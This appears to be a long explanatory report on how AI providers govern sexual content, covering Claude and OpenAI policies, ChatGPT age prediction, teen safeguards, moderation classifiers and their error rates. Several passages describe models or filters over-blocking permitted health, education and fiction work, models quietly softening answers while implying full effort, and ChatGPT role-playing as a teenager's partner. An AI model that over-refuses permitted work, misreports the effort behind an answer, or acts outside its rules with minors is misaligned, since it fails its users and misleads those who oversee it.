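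If an OpenAI model refused to translate a novelist's work, the novelist could cite the 2025 allowance and call the refusal an error. A Claude user has no such text to cite, and a literal reading of Anthropic's usage policy would support the refusal. However, Claude can in principle consider the whole book, whereas OpenAI's rule lets a model correct a comma but not supply a missing sentence, and few editors would consider that the important distinction. OpenAI's more predictable rule is probably more useful to a writer who has to know in advance whether a tool will do the job.

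### Whether an operator can permit explicit content

If the operator of a fiction app writes in its standing instructions that all users are verified adults and that explicit sex is allowed, that permission is not valid on Claude. Under the constitution, Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the operator allows. The usage policy forbids explicit content for all users, so an operator cannot permit it.

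The sentence may still change Claude's answer, because it makes an adult readership and a literary purpose more plausible. If training has left Claude close to writing a more explicit scene, that information could lead it to do so. The operator would then have obtained the content without permission. Anthropic could still stop a later answer with a classifier or act against the operator's account, and Claude's compliance would not be a defence.

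OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on erotica for adults, but the October 2025 Model Spec put the erotica rule above the developer's instructions, so developers could not override it just by stating that explicit sex was allowed. They could do better by describing the setting, for example a tool that established novelists use to revise manuscripts for an adult imprint. That description supplies the kind of artistic context in which the rule permits sensitive content.

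A coding project may include a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start. OpenAI expects its models to follow relevant instructions in such files when the user would plainly want that. A note in the file that the project is an adult site can therefore explain why the database contains explicit titles. But the file's authority comes from the user, so it can't authorise anything that the user couldn't.

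### The forms an answer takes

In the 2024 draft of OpenAI's Spec, the ideal reply to a request for shoplifting tips was just "I can't help with that." In September 2025, OpenAI changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as the limits allow and is open about what it leaves out. Even for a request for a story about a schoolchild having sex with a teacher, the approved answer in October 2025 refused the sexual content and then offered a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

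Softening is common in fiction because a scene can always end earlier. The model may end the scene before the sex, replace description with metaphor or skip to the next morning. OpenAI's approved answer to the request for a train story begins with a statement that the story won't be explicit. If a model softens a scene without disclosing it, the user may spend an hour rewording the prompt. Claude's constitution treats undisclosed softening as a form of dishonesty. Claude may decline all or part of a task, and needn't always give its reasons, but it shouldn't deliberately weaken a result while pretending to have done its best.

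When a model gives partial help, it completes some parts of a task and leaves out others. It might edit an entire chapter except for two paragraphs, or build an adult shop's catalogue page and leave the product descriptions blank. This is often more useful than a softened version, because the user can see what is missing and write it or get it elsewhere. But this depends on the model marking what it left out. In a long coding task, an unmarked blank field could reach the live site before anyone noticed it.

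To tell whether a model has complied with a sexual request or softened its answer, one has to know what the user asked for. A clinical explanation of intercourse fully answers a student's question but would be a poor response to a request for erotica. A love scene with little anatomical detail may be exactly what a romance writer wanted. A study that counts only outright refusals will miss most of the restraint in models' answers.

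## Age checks and ChatGPT's postponed adult mode

OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content to ChatGPT users it believes are under 18. Anyone can enter a false birthday when signing up, so the company also estimates users' ages from how they use the service. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that verified adults would be able to get erotica, but OpenAI has since postponed this "adult mode" without setting a new date.

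### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model bases its prediction on how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. No single signal is conclusive, since an account that asks about algebra on weekday evenings could belong to a pupil or a maths teacher.

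If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on its protections for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI says it also turns them on when it isn't confident about the user's age or has incomplete information. The account stays open. Predictions can change, so ChatGPT may start refusing a romantic role-play that it used to continue for a long-standing adult user. OpenAI then sends an email and shows a prompt to verify the user's age.

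The user can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If the user submits a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. The process isn't available to all accounts.

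A successful appeal restores the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT but doesn't unlock erotica. A novelist who has sent Persona a passport to prove their age is still subject to the Model Spec's limits on explicit writing for adults.

### The two kinds of error

Age prediction can mistake a minor for an adult, which exposes the minor to adult material. It can also mistake an adult for a minor, which restricts what they can do and pushes them to hand over a selfie or a passport. For any given predictor, OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

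Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. A cautious setting might catch 90 of them but also flag 90 of the 900 adults, so half of the 180 restricted accounts would belong to adults. A setting that required stronger evidence might flag only 18 adults but miss 40 minors. This hypothetical example shows why a single accuracy figure would be of little use in judging the system. Readers would need both error rates and the proportion of users who are minors.

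In a 2025 statement on teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy, OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version when in doubt about a user's age, and accepted that identity checks are "a privacy compromise for adults". The main argument for this choice is that an adult who is wrongly restricted will notice and can appeal, whereas a minor who gets the adult version has little reason to report it. But appealing is harder for some adults than others. For example, a person who writes about their own sexuality under a pseudonym may be unwilling to send a passport to a company they have never heard of, even with a promise to delete it.

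OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Particle's *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*, a news summary, mentions complaints from adults misclassified as minors. These complaints show that such errors happen, but not how often. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, warns that the opposite error could give millions of minors access to explicit content. That scale is plausible for a service with over a billion weekly users. If one user in 20 were a minor and the system missed one minor in ten, five million minors would have the adult version.

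A test from autumn 2026 gives more direct evidence that OpenAI's age checks miss minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as the start of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, sometimes repeating the age, but OpenAI never moved an account to the teen version or asked for proof of age.

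A few accounts can't establish an error rate, and seven days may be too short for a system that relies on patterns over time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with defaulting to the teen version when in doubt, since a user's claim to be 13 should create some doubt. One possible explanation is that one model writes the answers and another estimates ages, so a statement that shapes the answer may have little effect on the estimate. The institute warns that a parent who reads such an answer could wrongly conclude that the teen protections are on.

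### The adult mode's delays

Altman announced the adult mode on X in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it could restrict sexually explicit conversations to adults, and he linked the plan to a principle of treating "adult users like adults" (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI first scheduled the launch for December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. On March 10, 2026, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported another postponement. About two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely.

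OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would first conduct "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a passage from the newspaper's report that describes growing opposition over unhealthy attachments to AI and the exposure of minors to sexual content. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the plan had faced scrutiny inside the company and from investors.

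According to The Next Web, engineers also found it harder than expected to make models produce explicit material reliably after training them to avoid it. Training a model to write explicit scenes between consenting adults could also make it more likely to write ones that involve minors or lack consent.

Better age checks could keep more minors out of the adult mode, but they would not help an adult who becomes dependent on an erotic chatbot. If OpenAI takes its research on attachment seriously, even a perfect age predictor would not by itself justify a launch.

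The adult mode still appears to be unreleased as of early December 2026. In September, the Brazilian outlet A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the mode had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica still applied. In late November, OpenAI's help page on age prediction described verification as a way for adults to remove teen protections or to stop OpenAI from predicting their age. It didn't mention access to erotica.

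OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests), compares new ChatGPT models with their predecessor on difficult requests. The larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed OpenAI's rules on sexual content in 91.4% of cases, down from 97.0% for its predecessor. OpenAI says it also uses a safeguard outside the model to stop "graphic erotic content" from reaching users. This safeguard may therefore keep an adult from seeing an explicit scene that the model generated.

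### Rules and a separate version for teenagers

While the adult mode stalled, OpenAI tightened the rules for minors. On December 18, 2025, it added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers as teenagers, and be transparent. With these users, the model should take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, explicit content, and subjects such as self-harm and drugs.

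ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI will automatically place users in it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The announcement doesn't specify whether an age stated mid-chat counts. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* that OpenAI estimates ages and doesn't verify them.

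The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for teen accounts. It is not a separate app or model. One setting, "Reduce sensitive content", is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

The updated principles cover more than explicit material. ChatGPT shouldn't take part in first-person sexual role-play with a minor, even if it isn't explicit, and it shouldn't use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It should therefore refuse if a 16-year-old asks it to play a boyfriend on a first date, even though a school library would lend the same teenager a novel containing that scene. OpenAI's reason is that a chatbot playing a partner can draw a young user into a relationship with it, which a novel can't do in the same way.

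### Common Sense Media's test

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT for Teens changed anything. Its staff had already run a set of prompts on ChatGPT between July 13 and August 17, 2026, using accounts registered to teenagers. They repeated the prompts on similar accounts with the new version from August 25 to September 28. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period, mostly with default settings.

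ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in the set, both before and after the launch, so the refusals can't be attributed to the launch. It still gave generally age-appropriate advice on puberty and coming out.

ChatGPT was less reliable when a relationship was implied. It declined when a tester wrote "I want to kiss you", but when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were their partner. A jealous quarrel between partners is romantic role-play by most people's standards, and OpenAI's own principles seem to forbid it, so the institute's conclusion that ChatGPT didn't facilitate romantic role-play is true only of direct requests.

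Other failures led the institute to rate ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Psychiatrists judged that 201 of the prompts called for a referral to help. ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 33% of its answers to these prompts before the launch and in 23% afterwards. In a separate test on more than a dozen new accounts, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders triggered no alerts to parents. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

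The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, which would weaken its before-and-after comparison. OpenAI did replace ChatGPT's main models on August 6, during the first period. The drop in hotline referrals may therefore have little to do with ChatGPT for Teens. The testers left out image generation and voice conversations, so the good result on sexual role-play applies only to text.

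OpenAI disputed the findings and said that the testing didn't reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which draws on a report by TechCrunch. After seeing a draft, OpenAI had also told the institute that a parent's account must be linked to a teenager's for about three hours before alerts can arrive. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less time than that and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion. The objection about linking time weakens the evidence about alerts, but it doesn't affect the findings on refusals of sexual role-play or on accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

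### What OpenAI's under-18 scores measure

OpenAI published its own test results for under-18 users for the first time in the August system card. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, scored 0.984 on sexual content, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.971. The previous model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 0.888 originally and 0.962 after a June update. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions, so the latest gains may be due to chance.

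The score appears to be the share of answers that stay within OpenAI's rules for teenagers. If so, Luna broke the rules in about 16 of every 1,000 test answers. The rate should be lower in real conversations, because OpenAI built the test from some of the hardest examples in actual use and included attempts to trick the model. OpenAI also runs tests of this kind without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, which might catch some of the failures.

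A high score doesn't show that a model serves teenagers well, since a model could avoid every violation while refusing to explain contraception. The test measures how the model behaves under the rules for minors, not how accurately OpenAI predicts age, so the score of 0.984 doesn't apply to a 14-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult.

OpenAI has since released newer models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently" for users under 18.

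### Claude's adults-only service

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic limits its consumer service to adults. When OpenAI announced its under-18 principles, Anthropic was working on a new way to identify and remove younger users, as Roth reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*. An adult mistaken for a minor can therefore lose their account on Claude, but on ChatGPT they keep it and lose only some functions.

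Adult Claude users aren't allowed explicit content either, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids it for everyone. Protecting minors can't be the whole reason for the ban, since Anthropic doesn't accept them as users.

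## What automated classifiers detect, and where they err

A classifier for sexual content gives each text or image a score. When the score is above a threshold the operator has set, software acts, for example by blocking an answer or sending the material to a human reviewer. Because the score describes the content, it is little help in determining why someone submitted the material, whether the people in it consented or whether a business that sells it is lawful.

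### From a score to an action

OpenAI's Moderation API, its free checking service for developers, keeps these steps separate. A developer submits a text, and the service returns one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. A higher score means higher confidence that the category applies. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". One app might block everything above 0.5, while another might send everything above 0.9 to a moderator and let the rest through.

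A support reply to Jimstacy2 (2024), in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, warns against reading the classifier's scores as probabilities. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four out of five such texts are sexual. Developers have to find a suitable threshold by trying the classifier on examples from their own app, and may have to do so again when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model.

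Suppose three people submit the same explicit paragraph. A novelist wants it edited, a moderator wants it labelled, and a man wants to send it to a colleague who has told him to stop. A classifier that receives only the paragraph gives all three submissions the same score. Some classifiers are language models that also read the surrounding conversation. A stated purpose can change their score, but they can't check whether it is true.

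Safety filters can also interfere with research on harmful content. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini to rate material from TikTok, but Gemini's safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the inputs from being scored. Among inputs from searches on a known topic, it blocked about 4.8% of those on nudity and 2.6% of those on sexually suggestive content, but almost none on gambling, alcohol or dangerous challenges. These topic rates are based on only 23 blocked inputs. Even so, the pattern means that the study underestimates how much sexual material TikTok shows, one of the things it was designed to measure.

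### The categories that companies publish

OpenAI's "sexual" category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and the promotion of sexual services, so an escort agency's home page should be flagged even where the agency is legal. The category excludes sex education and wellness, so a leaflet on contraception should pass. The definition depends on the content's purpose, which the classifier can only infer from the words or the picture.

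A separate category, "sexual/minors", covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18. It works only on text. If a developer submits an image alone, the service doesn't check it for this category and returns a score of 0. A developer who mistakes that score for a clean result could let the image through. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the service is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

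When developers request moderation scores along with a generated answer, the check also covers the output of an agent's tools if that output appears in the conversation. An explicit file that a coding agent opens can therefore raise the score. A refusal can also raise it by discussing the harmful content the model declines to produce. A flag on an answer therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote anything explicit.

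OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that this classifier scores 0.950 for sexual text and 0.872 for sexual text involving minors. These scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect classifier would score 1. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rule, and recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision, and the curve plots this trade-off.

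The figures are useful for comparing categories. Sexual text has the highest score of the 13 categories, and threatening harassment has the lowest, at 0.637. The lower score for sexual content involving minors is plausible, because the classifier must also judge age. But the figures don't show how many flags are correct in real use. That depends on the threshold and on how common violations are, and violations are usually much more common in a test set than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI also ran these tests when it released the model in September 2024, although it published the document in June 2026.

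Microsoft's Azure filter grades sexual content as safe, low, medium or high. By default, Microsoft blocks both prompts and answers from the medium level upwards. Its definitions for text explain what this means for different users:

| Level | Examples of sexual text | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Education, medicine, news, mentions of romantic relationships | Allowed |
| Low | Mentions of anatomy or sex scenes in fiction, medical diagnoses, some accounts of trauma | Allowed |
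| Medium | Explicit descriptions of sexual activity, advertisements for sex toys, pornography discussed as a business | Blocked |
| High | Detailed sexual activity, solicitation, rape, any sexual content involving minors | Blocked |

An adult shop's catalogue can therefore trigger the default filter without containing any explicit sentences, and by Microsoft's definition this isn't an error. The image rules similarly rate sex shops and the backstage of a pornographic film as medium severity. In fiction, a chapter that only mentions a sex scene should pass, but a graphic chapter should not.

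Developers can change the threshold. The "low" setting blocks the most, because it flags everything from low severity upwards, but Microsoft misleadingly describes it as the least restrictive. A developer who wants to permit frank love scenes would choose "high", which Microsoft describes as the most restrictive.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters for its Gemini models have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, because Google considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Developers can turn on the filter for sexually explicit content and set it to block at a high, medium or low probability. They can't turn off the built-in protections against severe harms. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among these harms.

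The probability that content is harmful is separate from its severity. In Google's example, the classifier may be more confident that "The robot punched me" is violent than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would consider the slashing worse. Similarly, a blunt but mild sex scene could get a higher probability score than a euphemistic account of something much more disturbing. The basic Gemini API blocks content based on probability alone. Google's cloud platform for businesses also has a severity score, and its API uses both scores by default.

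Google's *Safety and content filters* defines the sexual category as "references to sexual acts or other lewd content". Read literally, this includes a school biology text, because the definition has no exception for education, as OpenAI's does. Google doesn't change the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, so a developer's tests stay valid for longer than they might with OpenAI's service.

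Developers can also run a classifier themselves, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, an open-weight guard model, which checks another model's inputs and outputs. It labels a text safe or unsafe and names the risk categories that apply. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's 14 categories, which Meta derived from its own usage policy. Llama Guard 3 separates erotica from sex crimes and child sexual exploitation, whereas Azure puts all of these under one heading. Guard models like this receive their list of categories in the prompt, so the operator of an adult fiction app can remove the erotica category and keep the one for child sexual exploitation.

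Anthropic discloses less about how it detects sexual content. Its classifiers are Claude models, each of which detects one type of harm. Anthropic states in its usage policy that its Safeguards Team monitors for violations and that it reports any CSAM it detects to the authorities. The policy doesn't specify whether any classifier detects consensual explicit material, what score would trigger an action, or how often the classifiers make mistakes. It forbids erotica, but a novelist can't tell from it how likely a permitted love scene is to be flagged.

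### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce more false flags than correct ones if violations are rare. The calculation needs three quantities. Prevalence, written π, is the share of all requests that violate the rule. Recall, r, is the share of violating requests that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of permitted requests that it flags by mistake. Then:

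precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all requests that the classifier flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.5% violate its rule on sexual content. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 violating requests and 9,950 of the 995,000 permitted ones. Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are correct, a precision of about 31%.

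These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what matters most:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| False-positive rate rises to 4% | 4,500 | 39,800 | 10% |
| Violations rise to 5% of requests | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

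Reducing false positives greatly improves precision, while catching every violation barely improves it. The last row shows that the same classifier can be fairly reliable on a service where violations are common but unreliable on one where they are rare.

Published tests suggest that a false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for some text classifiers. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a family of guard models. On text, different versions blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless queries and 2.32% to 2.80% of harmless answers. On harmless queries that combined text with other media, the averages were 0.11% to 0.60%. These rates cover all types of harm, so the rate for sexual content alone would be lower.

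Classifiers make more errors on harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The same tests included two collections of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench, and one version of *PGuard* wrongly flagged 6.12% of them on average. The other versions flagged between 13.63% and 15.35%, and a competing system flagged 22.41%. A romance writer's work probably resembles these prompts more than it resembles average traffic, since much of it is close to what the classifier is meant to detect.

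The chance of a false flag grows with repeated use. If each permitted message had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one. Real errors aren't independent, because a manuscript that triggers the classifier once will probably do so again. Some users would therefore get many false flags and others none.

A classifier with low precision can still be useful. In the original example, a reviewer without one would have to read 200 requests on average to find a violation, while about one in three flagged requests would be a violation. If a more careful check then kept 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, precision would rise to about 89%. But a provider that banned every account the classifier flagged would punish many people who had followed its rules.

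### Word lists and identity terms

Early filters often matched words. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded a hidden list of more than a thousand words in GitHub Copilot, then a new coding assistant. The list mixed slurs with political and demographic terms that are harmless in most code. A word list can't distinguish a word used as an insult from the same word in a test file for a moderation tool.

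Developers also used word lists to clean the web pages they trained language models on. Stranisci and colleagues included one such list of sexual words in their audit, which rejects any sentence containing a listed term. Earlier research had found that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers.

The audit tested whether newer systems avoid this problem. The researchers ran English sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin, taken from public web pages, through four training-data filters and three guard models. The guard models agreed with the list of sexual words more often than chance. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.25 and the other two about 0.50. This doesn't prove that they rely on individual words, because sexual words tend to appear in sexual sentences. But the other filters,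 which target slurs and toxic language, agreed with the guard models only weakly.

The guard models flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. The rates were 38.1% and 21.5% for Llama Guard 3, and 68.3% and 43.6% for Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, at rates of 30.1% and 19.4% for Llama Guard 3. All these rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because they cover only sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged.

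The gaps can't all count as errors. Pornographic sites use words for women and transgender people as search terms, so sentences containing those words may more often be sexual. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences to check the verdicts, and they would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guard models flagged. This figure is probably higher because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it broke a rule. The students recommended keeping one sentence that advertised call girls in Hyderabad. All three guard models flagged it, which would be correct under OpenAI's definition because that includes promoting sexual services.

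*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, found a related bias after sending about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The services relied heavily on terms for groups of people when detecting hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hatred, and material about LGBTQ, Black, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hatred expressed without obvious slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

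The audit matters to queer writers even though it didn't test sexual categories, because most services check several categories at once. A reclaimed slur in a love scene can trigger the hate filter even if the sexual filter lets the scene through. OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation model may be biased against some groups. It has tried to reduce this bias by training the model on artificial sentences that pair the same insult with different groups or with objects, so that it learns to respond to the insult and not the group.

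Evidence about sexual images is weaker. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical classifier that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They expected it to remove too much work by drag performers, transgender creators and queer sex workers, because it would treat queer bodies as sexual regardless of context. They also objected that creators often can't learn what triggered a removal. Auditors can test for these problems, but four people discussing a hypothetical system can't establish how often real classifiers make these mistakes.

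### Health questions and fiction

Health audits show that classifiers can wrongly flag text on a sexual subject under a category other than sexual content. *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested three safety classifiers on 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth, along with transcripts of TikTok videos and answers from language models. OpenAI's moderation model wrongly flagged 3.57% of user questions. One of these questions asked how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel, and the model labelled it as violence.

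Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the questions but 4.2% of the answers, mostly under its category for specialised advice. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged no questions and 0.5% of the answers. Balloli and colleagues caution against ranking the three models, because their developers trained them for different rules. Llama Guard 3's specialised-advice flags may not be errors, since almost any useful answer about pregnancy contains medical advice. A developer who wants such answers should switch off that category instead of waiting for a more accurate model.

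Complete products show a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounts for children sometimes blocked harmless homework questions about anatomy. The problem was worst when a question contained words associated with a forbidden category, even if its educational purpose was clear. Testing a whole product can't show whether the model or a separate classifier caused the block.

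On Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) reported that Azure's filter was blocking transcripts of psychology and psychiatry sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. Such blocks are likely because Microsoft's definitions put some accounts of sexual trauma at the low level but rape and violent sexual abuse at the high level. A patient's accurate account could therefore exceed the default threshold even if the classifier made no mistake, and the clinic would need a different setting.

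Some errors are harder to explain. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a user complained that Azure had blocked a question in their app as "Sexual (medium)". The question asked people in French whether they preferred formal or informal address. The user suspected that the filter was stricter in French than in English. Microsoft trains and tests the text filter in eight languages, including French, so missing language support isn't an obvious cause. Complaints like this show that strange errors occur, but not how common they are, because people rarely post about requests that go through.

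Audits of encyclopedia articles provide a rough comparison for factual writing. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, submitted them to OpenAI's moderation service, and asked several chat models to repeat them. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion, with no announced change of policy. The researchers noted that Texas legislators were then passing a bill on mailing abortion drugs, but they had no evidence that it caused the change.

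There is less direct evidence about sexual content in fiction. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier audit which found that OpenAI's moderation system flagged television violence more readily than the programmes' age ratings would justify. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined what chat models say about books that people have tried to restrict in the United States. GPT-4o and Claude mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers about these books, although only about 60% to 70% of the books contained any.

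The researchers explain this as an exaggerated stereotype. They estimate that 65% of the restricted books and 5% of the unrestricted ones contain sexual content. A model that exaggerates adds a fraction of this 60-point difference to the 65%. The fraction was about 0.22 for Claude, which gives a predicted rate of 78%, and about 0.53 for GPT-4o, which gives 97%.

This study tested how chat models describe books, not how classifiers score passages. It is still relevant to Anthropic, whose classifiers are versions of Claude. If a classifier inherited the same association, it might rate a passage from a controversial novel as more sexual than it is. Outsiders can't test this because they can't run the classifier on the passages.

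### Reading an error message

Users often infer more from error messages than the messages contain. Some messages name the category that caused a block, but others identify only a type of filter.

| Message or code | Where it appears | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "content_filter" | Azure | Content reached the blocking threshold; the attached details name the category |
| "safety" | Gemini API | A safety filter blocked the input or the answer |
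| "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" | Google's cloud platform | A fixed filter blocked the content, usually as suspected CSAM |
| "RECITATION" | Google's cloud platform | The answer may have reproduced existing material |
| "MAX_TOKENS" | Google's cloud platform | The answer reached its maximum length |
| "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | Claude | Generally, the answer may have reproduced an existing work |

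A love scene that breaks off halfway may have reached a length limit rather than triggered a filter. A developer can confirm this by checking the code returned with the response. When the adjustable filter on Google's cloud platform blocks an answer, the platform also returns a rating for each category, so the developer can see whether the sexual category was responsible. Users don't get this information if the app shows them only "Something went wrong".

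"PROHIBITED_CONTENT" deserves more attention than an ordinary safety code because it usually concerns suspected child abuse material, and changing the adjustable settings won't remove the block. The code alone doesn't prove that the user submitted such material, because it can also appear for other reasons and the classifier can make mistakes.

The Claude message generally concerns copying, so it is not evidence of a flag for sexual content. An editor who gets it while working on a published novel could try a chapter from the same book that contains no sex. If that chapter also triggers the message, copying is the more likely cause. Anthropic recognises that users may get the message without trying to copy anything, but it may warn people who deliberately try to extract copyrighted text, and may suspend them if they persist.

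Other messages don't make the cause clear because they don't name a category. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes returned an error that OpenAI's documentation didn't list, beginning "Invalid prompt: we've limited access to this content for safety reasons". The Chinese model DeepSeek returned "Content Exists Risk".

A model's own explanation for a refusal can also be unreliable. In the researchers' first run with GPT-4.1, 103 of the 166 refusals cited the text's length. But the model had repeated longer texts, and it still refused some of the pages after the researchers shortened them.

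## What happens when a coding project contains adult content

A developer might use a coding agent to do most of the programming for a lawful subscription site where adult performers sell videos of themselves and everyone in the videos has agreed to appear. Anthropic and OpenAI allow most of this work because most of the code is the same as on any other video site. Problems are more likely to come from the text and images stored with the code, and from requests for explicit sample text or a feature that undresses people in photographs.

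### Six tasks on one site

The table applies the two companies' rules to six tasks. Its entries are inferences, because neither usage policy mentions a site like this. The OpenAI entries also rely on the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised.

| Task | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules | What is most likely to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gate and payments | Allowed | Allowed | The model, if it mistakes the subject for explicit content |
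| Database with sexual tag names | Probably allowed; inventing fetish tags is doubtful | Probably allowed | An input classifier |
| Upload moderation filter | Allowed, with limits on training a filter | Allowed, with narrower limits on training | Checks on the uploads themselves |
| Editing existing explicit text | Prohibited if read literally | Allowed for text the user supplies | The model or a classifier |
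| Writing explicit sample text | Prohibited | No general ban, but the model should leave out explicit detail | The model or an output classifier |
| Undressing people in uploaded photos | Prohibited | Prohibited | The model, then account enforcement |

An age gate helps the site obey OpenAI's rule against exposing minors to sexual content, so refusing to write one would be hard to justify. It is less clear whether OpenAI's rules allow gates that estimate age from a selfie. OpenAI prohibits the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on biometric data, which, read literally, could include estimating age from a face. But the examples it gives are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, and OpenAI itself offers ChatGPT users a selfie check. The prohibition may also apply only when an OpenAI model estimates the age, not when it just writes the code.

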